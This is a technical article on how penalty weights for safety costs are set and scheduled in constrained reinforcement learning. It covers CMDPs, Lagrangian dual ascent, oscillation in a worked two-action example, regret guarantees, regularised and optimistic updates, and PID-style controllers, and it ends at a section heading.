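# Scheduling safety penalties during reinforcement learning

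## Constraints, costs and penalty weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, now usually a neural network. Training consists of running the policy, recording which actions led to more reward, shifting the policy towards those actions, and repeating, often over many millions of steps. Most tasks come in episodes, for instance one trip across a room, and the reward summed over an episode is the return. The approach suits problems where scoring a behaviour is easier than working out a good one, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei observe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

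An agent that learns this way will sometimes try harmful things. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks for studying this problem, gives the example of a factory arm that flails at random early in training and could hit people working nearby. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a separate measure of unsafe behaviour, called the cost, multiplied by a weight. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have long asked how large that weight should be and how it should change during training.

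### The constrained problem

A designer could also put everything into the reward instead of using a separate cost. OpenAI illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine, chosen before training, for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the most profitable policy is to drive recklessly and pay the fines. The designer presumably had an acceptable collision rate in mind, which is awkward to express as a fine.

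The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts the acceptable rate into the problem directly. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version, which Ray and colleagues take from a 1999 book by Altman, adds a cost and a cost limit $d$. The task is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

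$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected total cost:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Some authors drop the discount and add up the rewards and costs over a finite episode. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough for the discussion here. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this set-up.

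In Safety Gym, the cost is by default 1 on any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or knocking a vase, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A policy meets this limit if every episode has a cost of 25, but also if half have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 50. Researchers who object to this can instead cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some figure, the expected cost across the worst few per cent of episodes, or the expected cost in each state separately. Most work on penalty weights uses the plain average.

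Ray and colleagues give two further reasons for keeping cost apart from reward. Safety requirements usually saturate, meaning that once a system is safe enough, lowering the cost further has no useful benefit. A limit can express this, but a fixed penalty can't. Costs may also carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. They also address the objection that a designer who can write a bad reward function can write a bad cost function too, so that constraints only move the problem. They answer that people can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards. That seems fair, but a limit on the wrong cost still won't make a system safe, whatever penalty weight is chosen.

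### The penalised objective

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number and have no place for a limit. The usual way round this is to maximise

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The factor $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Optimisation theorists call it a Lagrange multiplier when its value comes from solving a companion problem, called the dual problem. For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so it does not affect which policy is best. Maximising $L$ is therefore the same as running an ordinary algorithm on the modified reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. The method's main appeal is that existing code needs almost no changes.

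Fixing $\lambda$ also removes the limit from the problem. An agent training under a limit of 10 faces exactly the same task as one training under a limit of 400. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed penalties in deep learning partly because the model's final level of cost is a by-product of the coefficient, and a developer who lowers the coefficient relaxes the requirement while appearing only to tune a setting.

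The penalty weight sets how much reward each unit of cost cancels. At $\lambda = 2$, one unit of cost cancels two units of reward. If the weight is too low, the agent gains more reward from unsafe behaviour than the penalty takes away, and the policy exceeds the cost limit. If it is too high, the policy becomes overly cautious and earns little reward, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Ray and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to learn anything if the penalty is very severe.

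Practitioners can't calculate the right weight from the limit before training, because it also depends on how much extra reward the environment offers per unit of cost, which is one of the things they use training to find out. So they guess a weight, train, check the cost, and adjust. In a supervised learning example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a bisection search took seven full training runs to find an acceptable coefficient. In another of their tests, a classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried twenty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. Fourteen gave averages of 54% or less, and the other six gave 75% or more. They concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient that gave a result in between. For some problems, however, no such coefficient exists.

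### A two-action example

In a simple example, each episode is a single decision between two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, while action B has reward 0.4 and cost 0. The cost limit is 0.25.

A policy here is a number $p$, the probability of taking A. Its expected reward is $p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.6p$, and its expected cost is $p$. Reward rises with $p$, so the best permitted policy takes A as often as the limit allows, a quarter of the time, and earns $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.55$. A policy that never randomises has to choose B, which earns 0.4.

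Now hand the problem to a learner that maximises the penalised objective with a fixed weight. Substituting gives

$$L(p,\lambda) = 0.4 + 0.6p - \lambda(p - 0.25) = 0.4 + 0.25\lambda + (0.6 - \lambda)\,p.$$

This is a straight line in $p$ with slope $0.6 - \lambda$. The line rises when $\lambda$ is below 0.6, so the learner takes only A, and falls when $\lambda$ is above 0.6, so the learner takes only B.

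| Weight $\lambda$ | Best policy under the penalty | Reward | Cost | Value of $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | always A | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | any mixture | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | always B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.575 |
| 2 | always B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

A weight of 0.59 gives four times the permitted cost, and a weight of 0.61 gives none. At exactly 0.6 the slope is zero and every policy scores 0.55. The right mixture, $p = 0.25$, is therefore optimal, but so are "always A" and "always B", and sampling noise will determine which policy the learner ends up with.

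The smallest value in the last column, 0.55, occurs at $\lambda = 0.6$ and equals the best reward that any permitted policy can earn. A search for the weight that gives the lowest maximum of $L$ would therefore find the correct penalty weight and the best achievable reward, but it would still not determine which policy to follow. For CMDPs in general, the agreement between these two values is a theorem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) discusses this theorem and cautions that recovering the value does not amount to recovering the policy.

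Their own example has the same problem in a less artificial setting. An agent patrols two regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each. Subject to that, it should spend as much time as possible in a base state between them, which it must leave on the next step. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. Suppose instead that the designer gives a fixed bonus for time in each region and a reward of 1 for time at base. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as possible, which is half the time, and nothing makes it split the other half evenly between the regions. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward.

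The general reason is that every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas a constrained one may have only optimal policies that do. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the belief that one can find the optimal weight and then solve the penalised problem "the scalarization fallacy". The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

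Some statements in the literature seem to contradict this. Spoor and colleagues write that at the optimal weight the penalised problem is equivalent to the constrained one. This is true when only one policy maximises the penalised objective at that weight, but false in the example above. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), whose algorithm many later methods build on, states that the penalised solution converges to the constrained one as the weight increases. In the two-action case, increasing the weight leads to B, which is permitted and has a reward of 0.4 but is not the best permitted policy.

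How much this problem matters in practice depends on the shape of the curve of best achievable return against cost. In the example, the curve is a straight segment from B, at cost 0 and return 0.4, to A, at cost 1 and return 1, with slope 0.6. A fixed weight $\lambda$ selects the place where one more unit of cost adds exactly $\lambda$ return. On a smoothly bending curve that place is a single point, and a fixed weight works. On a straight segment the learner ends up at one end or the other. With finitely many states and actions, the curve of a CMDP is a chain of straight segments, so fixed weights reliably reach only the corners. If the corners are close together, the error is small and tolerable. The shape varies a good deal between tasks, judging by the curves that Spoor and colleagues measured on simulated robots.

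The problem is worse when the policy cannot randomise. Suppose the example has a cautious third action C, with reward 0.5 and cost 0.25. C meets the limit exactly and beats B, so a designer who needs a predictable system would want it. But C scores 0.5 under the penalised objective whatever the weight, and either A or B always scores at least 0.55, so no weight makes C the best choice. Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous version, which is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, but a coefficient below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, a coefficient above 1 gives $x = 0$, and at exactly 1 only those two endpoints tie. The need for predictability is realistic. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that randomisation is hard to justify in, say, autonomous driving, where someone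 may have to explain afterwards why the car did what it did.

Extreme limits are the exception. If the limit in the original two-action example is 0, any weight above 0.6 gives the right policy. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for systems that must never fail: some finite penalty is always enough, and a larger one does not harm the optimal policy. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, which is a reason to choose a very large one. However, the theorem concerns only the optimal policy, and an agent that receives very large penalties early in training may never reach it. When the limit allows some cost, erring toward a larger penalty no longer reliably preserves the optimal policy.

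### Soft penalties and hard rules

A penalty discourages some actions but leaves all of them available. The two-action example limits the average cost to 0.25, but a single decision costs either 0 or 1, so even the best permitted policy takes the costly action in one episode out of four. Spoor and colleagues write that these methods "are not strict constraint enforcers by design".

A hard rule blocks dangerous actions. For the factory arm, OpenAI suggests a barrier around the robot, or a switch that shuts it down whenever a person comes too close. Software can similarly intercept each action the policy proposes and replace it with the nearest one that a model predicts to be safe. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) goes further by enforcing formally stated constraints during exploration on an agent that learns from images. All of these methods require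 knowing in advance which actions are dangerous in which situations. A penalty needs only a cost signal after the fact, so it remains in use where the danger is hard to describe in advance.

Ramirez and colleagues sensibly advise designers to enforce non-negotiable requirements by construction wherever the problem's structure allows it, and to reserve fixed penalties for preferences. Penalty weights that change during training are for the many cases in between, where there is a real limit but no known way to build it in, although no schedule can make a penalty rule out violations.

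### Clocks, goals and dials

A step is a moment within an episode at which the agent acts. An epoch is a round of training in which the algorithm collects a batch of experience and updates the policy. In the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, an epoch was 20,000 steps and a run was 35 million steps, or 1,750 epochs. The weight is typically set once per epoch, based on that epoch's costs. A schedule is the sequence of values that the weight or the limit takes over the run. It is open-loop if the designer writes it down beforehand, and closed-loop if each value depends on the results so far.

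Designers also want both a safe final policy and few violations during training, meaning little cost above the limit while the agent is still learning. Violations during training hardly matter in a simulator, where no one gets hurt, but they matter a great deal if the robot is learning in a real factory. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world as tasks grew too complex to simulate, so they proposed reporting three numbers for every run: the final policy's return, its cost, and the average cost per step over the whole of training.

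A learner can meet the cost limit on average over training without meeting it throughout or ending with a good policy. Suppose a learner in the two-action example spends 25 epochs taking only A and then 75 taking only B. Its average cost over the run is 0.25, exactly the limit, and its average reward is 0.55, exactly the optimum. Yet for 25 epochs it ran at four times the permitted cost, and its final policy earns only 0.4. Reversing the order leaves the averages the same, but training then ends with a policy that always takes A. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure cannot distinguish a run that swings wildly from a steady one. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the standard theoretical guarantees apply to the average of all the policies along the way, not to the last iterate, the policy that training ends with. People normally deploy the last iterate, because averaging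 the parameters of neural networks does not average their behaviour.

A designer can schedule the penalty weight directly, starting it low so that the agent learns the task and raising it later. The designer can also start with a loose cost limit and tighten it, or keep the limit below the true one throughout. Spoor and colleagues raise the last option because individual runs broke the true limit even under methods that met it on average. As explained earlier, changing the limit has no effect unless some rule compares cost with the limit and adjusts the weight accordingly.

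Such a rule introduces the remaining setting, the weight's own learning rate, which determines how far the weight moves in response to a given violation. Ramirez and colleagues find that choosing this rate badly does less harm than choosing a fixed weight badly. They argue that with a bad rate the agent still solves the right problem, though poorly, whereas a bad fixed weight gives it the wrong problem to solve. Researchers disagree about whether the weight should move more slowly or more quickly than the policy. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* moves it more slowly, as most of the literature does. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that it should move more quickly, and supports this with a simulation of one state and two actions in which a slow weight left the policy swinging between its two extremes.

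## Raising the weight after violations: dual ascent

In the two-action example, the correct penalty weight was the one at which the maximum of the penalised objective was lowest. For CMDPs in general, finding that weight means solving the min-max problem

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)\Big].$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the inner learner, handles the maximisation over policies. The highest score at each weight, $D(\lambda)$, is the dual function. Each policy's score is a straight line in $\lambda$, so $D$ is the maximum of a set of straight lines, which is always convex. Any local minimum of $D$ is therefore also its global minimum, however complicated the environment, and a search that keeps going downhill will reach it. In the example, "always A" scores $1 - 0.75\lambda$ and "always B" scores $0.4 + 0.25\lambda$. The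 maximum of these two lines is a V with its lowest point at $\lambda = 0.6$, where its height is 0.55.

The slope of $D$ is easy to measure. On A's side it is $-0.75$, because A's cost of 1 exceeds the limit by 0.75. On B's side it is $+0.25$, because B's cost of 0 is below the limit by 0.25. A program can therefore run the policy that is best at the current weight, count its cost, and step downhill:

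$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight's learning rate, and the maximum with 0 stops the penalty from becoming a bonus for unsafe behaviour. This rule is called dual ascent because textbooks state the original problem as a minimisation, which makes the dual problem a maximisation. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, so its dual problem is a minimisation, and some authors call the same rule dual descent. Strictly, the inner learner should finish training before each weight update, but that takes a lot of computation. Most implementations therefore alternate a little policy training with one weight update, and researchers call these primal-dual methods.

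Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the weight as a memory of past violations. If it starts at zero and never hits the floor, it equals $\eta$ times the sum of all violations so far, with epochs below the limit counting as negative. Hitting the floor can only make it larger. After $K$ epochs the average violation is therefore at most $\lambda_K/(\eta K)$, and this bound goes to zero as $K$ grows if the weight stays bounded. Most of the theory is devoted to proving that the weight stays bounded and that the reward also reaches the right value.

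### Why the rule should work

The minimum of $D$ is never lower than the best return a permitted policy can earn, but it could be higher. The difference is called the duality gap. If there is a gap, minimising $D$ does not solve the original constrained problem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for CMDPs, even though non-convex problems often have one and the return of a CMDP is not a concave function of the policy.

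Their proof replaces each policy with its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are linear in these shares, and the set of achievable shares is convex. So for any two policies, there is a third whose shares, return and cost are all, say, 30:70 blends of theirs. The curve of best return against cost limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so the duality gap is zero. The argument depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability is known only to lie in some range. The gap there is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

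The theorem also requires bounded rewards and costs, and a strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose cost is strictly below the limit. This second requirement, known as Slater's condition, keeps the correct weight finite. In the example, B has 0.25 to spare. At the correct weight $\lambda^*$, B's penalised score of $0.4 + 0.25\lambda^*$ cannot exceed the maximum of 0.55, so $\lambda^*$ is at most $0.15/0.25 = 0.6$. If B had less to spare, the bound would be looser. If no policy meets the limit at all, the weight never stops rising. If B's cost were 0.3, a learning rate of 0.2 would add at least 0.01 to the weight in every epoch, whatever the agent did.

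The blended policies in the proof must also be available to the learner. Suppose it must pick one of A, B and the cautious action C, which had reward 0.5 and cost 0.25, and cannot mix them. The best permitted return is then 0.5, but the minimum of $D$ is still 0.55, so the gap is 0.05. For policies described by finitely many parameters, Paternain and colleagues prove only that the gap is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if the class can match any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state. At a discount factor of 0.99, $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is $100\epsilon$. They also trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they forced larger blocks of cells to share the same action probabilities, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent never learned the task.

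Finally, the measured slope is only right if the policy really is the best one for the current weight, so the policy has to keep up. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, which lists a 2005 algorithm by Vivek Borkar among its predecessors, lets both learning rates shrink over time. With $\eta_1(k)$ for the weight and $\eta_2(k)$ for the policy, it requires

$$\sum_k \eta_1(k) = \sum_k \eta_2(k) = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \big(\eta_1(k)^2 + \eta_2(k)^2\big) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\eta_1(k)}{\eta_2(k)} \to 0.$$

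The infinite sums allow the weight and the policy to move as far as necessary. The finite sum of squares makes the effect of sampling noise fade. The ratio condition makes the weight change more and more slowly relative to the policy, so the policy trains against a nearly constant weight. Rates of $1/k$ for the weight and $1/k^{0.6}$ for the policy satisfy all three conditions.

The paper concludes that training converges to a fixed point that is only locally optimal, and that the policy there meets the limit if every local minimum of the cost does. It defends this assumption with the example of a robot under a torque limit, which can always reach a permitted policy if gradient descent can lead it to apply no torque.

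### What changes with neural networks

The zero duality gap over all policies is a property of the environment, so it still holds when the policy is a neural network. Slater's condition also still holds, though the existence of a strictly feasible policy helps little until training has reached one.

The richness of the policy class is more doubtful. Paternain and colleagues concede that commonly used networks mostly output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A single bell curve over steering angles, for example, cannot put a quarter of its probability on hard left and the rest on hard right. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the inner learner gets within some fixed distance of the best score at every weight, which is very hard to check for a large network. When they replaced an exact solver with a single gradient step in the grid task, the gap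 shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero.

The assumption about local minima in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* is just as hard to check. The paper's experiments on six simulated robots, with average torque limited to 25%, suggest that the method gets close to the limit but not exactly to it. Three robots finished slightly over the limit, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%, and one finished far below it, at 15.2%. Many implementations also keep the learning rates constant, which breaks the conditions above.

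Dual ascent can fail to settle even with a perfect inner learner.

### A weight that cycles

In the two-action example, now with a limit of 0.25, the learner can mix A and B in any proportion. It finds an exactly optimal policy in every epoch and chooses B when there is a tie. The weight starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.2. An epoch of A raises the weight by $0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.15$, and an epoch of B lowers it by $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$.

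| Epoch | Weight | Policy | Cost | Reward | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always A | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | always A | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | always A | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | always A | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | always B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.55 | always A | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.70 | always B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.65 | always B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.60 | always B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

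From epoch 6 on, the weight cycles through 0.55, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Each cycle has one epoch of A and three of B, so the average cost is 0.25 and the average reward is $(1 + 3 \times 0.4)/4 = 0.55$. These averages match the best policy within the cost limit, but no single policy in the cycle achieves them. Stopping training at a random epoch gives "always A" a quarter of the time, at four times the permitted cost, and otherwise "always B", which earns less reward than the limit allows. The weight reaches the correct value, 0.60, in every cycle, but all mixtures of A and B have the same penalized reward at that weight, so it doesn't single out the right mixture.

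A smaller learning rate does not help. Lowering it to $\eta = 0.02$ narrows the weight's range from 0.15 to 0.015, but the policy still alternates between one epoch of A and three of B. The start is also worse, with 40 epochs of A instead of four before the first B. Slowing the weight down further, as the timescale conditions require, has the same effect. Proofs based on those conditions normally assume that the best policy changes smoothly with the weight, but here it jumps.

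Learning by gradient steps adds another delay. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on their patrol task, in which the policy should switch when a region's weight passes 1. In one late cycle, the weight passed 1 after about 382,000 training rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The weight kept rising in between, which made the temporary violations larger than under a policy that switches at once.

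### Averages and last iterates

This behaviour is consistent with the theorems. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, given a strictly feasible policy, bounded rewards and unbiased measurements, dual ascent with a perfect inner learner meets the constraints on average over an endless run. They also show that the average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is a bound on the difference between cost and limit. In the example $B$ is 0.75, so the shortfall can be at most about 0.056, and in the long run it is zero. These guarantees do not apply to the policy at any particular epoch.

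One way to use such a guarantee is to store every policy from training and draw one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that any single stored policy may violate the limit badly. A run as long as those in Spoor and colleagues' robot experiments would require storing 1,750 networks. The random draw is harmless in the two-action example because the right policy is itself a weighted coin toss. It is more harmful in a task with many steps, because some episodes would run entirely under a policy that ignores the limit.

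Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep the dual ascent rule running after training. They give the policy the current weight as an extra input and train it on many different weights. During deployment, the weight rises and falls with the agent's record of violations, and the policy changes its behaviour accordingly. In their test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The method suits requirements on long-run averages, such as patrol times. It is a poor fit for collisions, because later safe behaviour does not undo a crash.

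The same objection applies to guarantees about training itself. The usual measure is regret, a running total of how far the learner has fallen short. The two ways of computing it for the constraint are

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

Weak regret lets caution in one episode cancel a violation in another, and in the two-action run it never exceeds 3.5, however long training lasts. Strong regret counts only the violations, and in the same run it grows by 0.75 every four epochs for as long as training continues.

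### Regret bounds without cancellation

Researchers look for sublinear bounds, under which total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, so the average per episode goes to zero. If strong regret is sublinear, violations above any fixed size become rare. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first sublinear bounds on strong regret for dual ascent and its relatives, proving that strong regret for both reward and constraints can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors.

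They use the augmented Lagrangian, an older optimisation technique that makes the penalty curved instead of straight. In the notation used here, the inner learner maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)^2.$$

Each further unit of cost is now penalized more than the last, so mixing the actions can be better than always playing either one. In the two-action example, the best probability of A becomes $0.25 + (0.6 - \lambda)/\eta$, cut off at 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.2$, the learner still plays only A for the first four epochs. The weight then reaches 0.6, the formula gives 0.25, and the violation is zero, so the weight and the policy stop changing. With $\eta = 1$, the weight reaches 0.6 after a single epoch. Large steps therefore help here, although they don't stop the cycle under a linear penalty, and the 2023 algorithm increases $\eta$ from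 episode to episode.

The inner problem is no longer ordinary reinforcement learning, though, so standard code cannot solve it unmodified. The algorithm has to solve a series of planning problems in each episode, and with the learning rates in the proof, the bound on their number grows as the fifth power of the episode count. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that episodes have a fixed length, and that the designer already has a policy that satisfies the constraints by a known margin. Müller and colleagues (2023) argue that this last assumption is often realistic. For example, a racing team may well have a controller that keeps the car on the track at low speed. The algorithm first runs the safe policy for a while to learn about the environment.

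### Regularised updates

A cheaper remedy keeps the straight penalty and changes the objective so that there is a single best policy at every weight. The usual addition is a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. In the two-action example the best probability of A is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 0.6)/\tau}},$$

which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as the weight passes 0.6. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, dual ascent brings the cost below 0.3 by the ninth epoch and then settles at a weight of 0.71 and a cost of exactly 0.25. With $\tau = 0.01$ the curve is so steep that the same learning rate overshoots and the oscillation returns. Less regularisation demands smaller steps.

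Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, also shrink the weight slightly at each update, which steadies primal-dual methods that take only one policy step at a time:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\tau)\,\lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

(They also cap the weight from above.) Shrinking makes the weight settle where the violation equals $\tau\lambda$ instead of zero. At $\tau = 0.1$, the two-action learner would settle at a cost of about 0.32. The designer therefore has to make $\tau$ small, which slows training.

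The 2024 paper proves that the last iterate converges for any number of constraints, and that strong regret over $K$ episodes grows no faster than $K^{0.93}$ when the environment is unknown. It assumes finitely many states and actions, fixed-length episodes, and the existence of a strictly feasible policy, though the designer doesn't need to know that policy. These guarantees are weak in practice. Ignoring constants, the bound on regret per episode, $K^{0.93}/K$, is still about 0.38 after a million episodes. Even with exact knowledge of every policy's value, the number of iterations in the convergence theorem grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error multiplies that number by about a thousand. The paper also notes that no algorithm can explore an unknown CMDP without any violations unless it has extra information, because it cannot identify an unsafe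 action before trying it.

Müller and colleagues (2024) report simulations that are more encouraging than their theoretical bounds. They generated a small random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made cost oppose reward, because otherwise the constraint would be easy to satisfy and there would be no oscillation. The plain primal-dual method kept violating the limit indefinitely, while the regularised one settled. A higher learning rate made the plain method oscillate faster, but no learning rate made the oscillations smaller. However, they found the settings that worked well by trial and error. With the settings from the proof, the benefit of regularisation took many episodes to appear.

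Lu and colleagues later improved these rates, using the same two kinds of regularisation and one policy step per weight update. If they first train the policy thoroughly at the starting weight, the number of steps grows only as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many steps. With more policy steps per update, the exponent falls towards 2. Unlike many earlier proofs, theirs does not require every state of the environment to be a possible starting state. It still requires a strictly feasible policy, and the main theorems assume that each policy is evaluated exactly. The theorems cover finite problems and log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features and are much simpler than deep networks.

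Their algorithm ends by freezing the weight and training a policy from scratch against it. Without regularisation this would fail, as the two-action example showed at a weight of 0.6. With an entropy bonus of $\tau = 0.1$, a frozen weight of 0.71 gives the right mixture, and a small error in the weight has little effect. For example, a weight of 0.70 gives a cost of 0.27. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends the regularised approach to agents that explore without a model of the environment, and its analysis accounts for errors in fitting the policy and estimating its value.

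### Optimistic updates

Other methods counter the oscillation by looking ahead. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which one player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other changes $y$ to lower it. If both take simultaneous gradient steps of size $\alpha$, each step multiplies their distance from the solution, $x = y = 0$, by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$, so they spiral outwards. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they are about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps. Each player reacts to where the other was, much as a penalty weight is updated using violations by a policy that has since changed.

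An optimistic method first makes a provisional move for both policy and weight, using the previous provisional values as a forecast. It then returns to where it was and makes the real move in response to the new provisional values. In the $xy$ game, with the same step size, this reduces the distance to less than 1% of its starting value over 1,000 steps. Moskovitz and colleagues had already used the idea in ReLOAD and reported good experimental results, but Müller and colleagues (2024) note that its convergence proof covers an idealised version with no efficient implementation.

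Li and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for a setting from language model training, in which a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy. They assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, rewards are bounded, the reference policy gives every possible response some minimum probability, and the learner can choose any distribution over responses. For policies with parameters, such as neural networks, they show only that training ends near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the estimation error and on how well the network can represent the right policy. This result comes closer to deep learning than the others, but the distance from the optimum may not be small.

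### Adaptive learning rates

Since the penalised reward changes whenever the weight does, a learning rate that suited the policy early in training may not suit it later. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on a simulated car with a cost limit of 10. A policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when the weight was fixed at 1, but worse when it was fixed at 5.

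They derive a rule from how quickly the gradient of the penalised objective can change. If $L_R$ bounds this for the reward and $L_C$ for the cost, the combined bound is $L(\lambda) = L_R + \lambda L_C$, which grows with the weight. Steeper changes call for shorter steps, and two versions of the analysis give policy learning rates of

$$\frac{1}{2L(\lambda)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mu}{2L(\lambda)^2},$$

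where $\mu$ measures how strongly the objective curves around its optimum. Although the title might suggest otherwise, only the policy's learning rate adapts. The weight's own rate stays constant in the theory.

The proofs assume bounded costs and an objective that curves like a bowl in the policy's parameters. Chen and colleagues admit that this curvature is generally absent in reinforcement learning, but suggest that it may exist near a local optimum. Assuming it also guarantees a single best policy at every weight, which rules out the ties behind the two-action cycle. An adaptive rate could not break that cycle anyway, because the learner there already responds perfectly. On four simulated robot tasks, with two standard learning algorithms, the adaptive version matched or beat constant learning rates and trained more steadily. An adaptive rate can reduce the extra error that comes from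 a policy lagging behind its weight, which probably explains much of this result. The practical version of the algorithm updates the weight using proportional, integral and derivative gains, the three settings of a standard industrial feedback controller.

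## Treating the weight as a feedback controller

Those three gains come from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), which treats a training run as a feedback loop, like the cruise control in a car. Cruise control measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose, and adjusts the throttle. In a training run, the cost corresponds to the measured speed, the cost limit to the chosen speed, and the penalty weight to the throttle. Dual ascent is one of many possible controllers, and it responds only to the accumulated error. Engineers call this integral control.

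### Why the weight lags behind the cost

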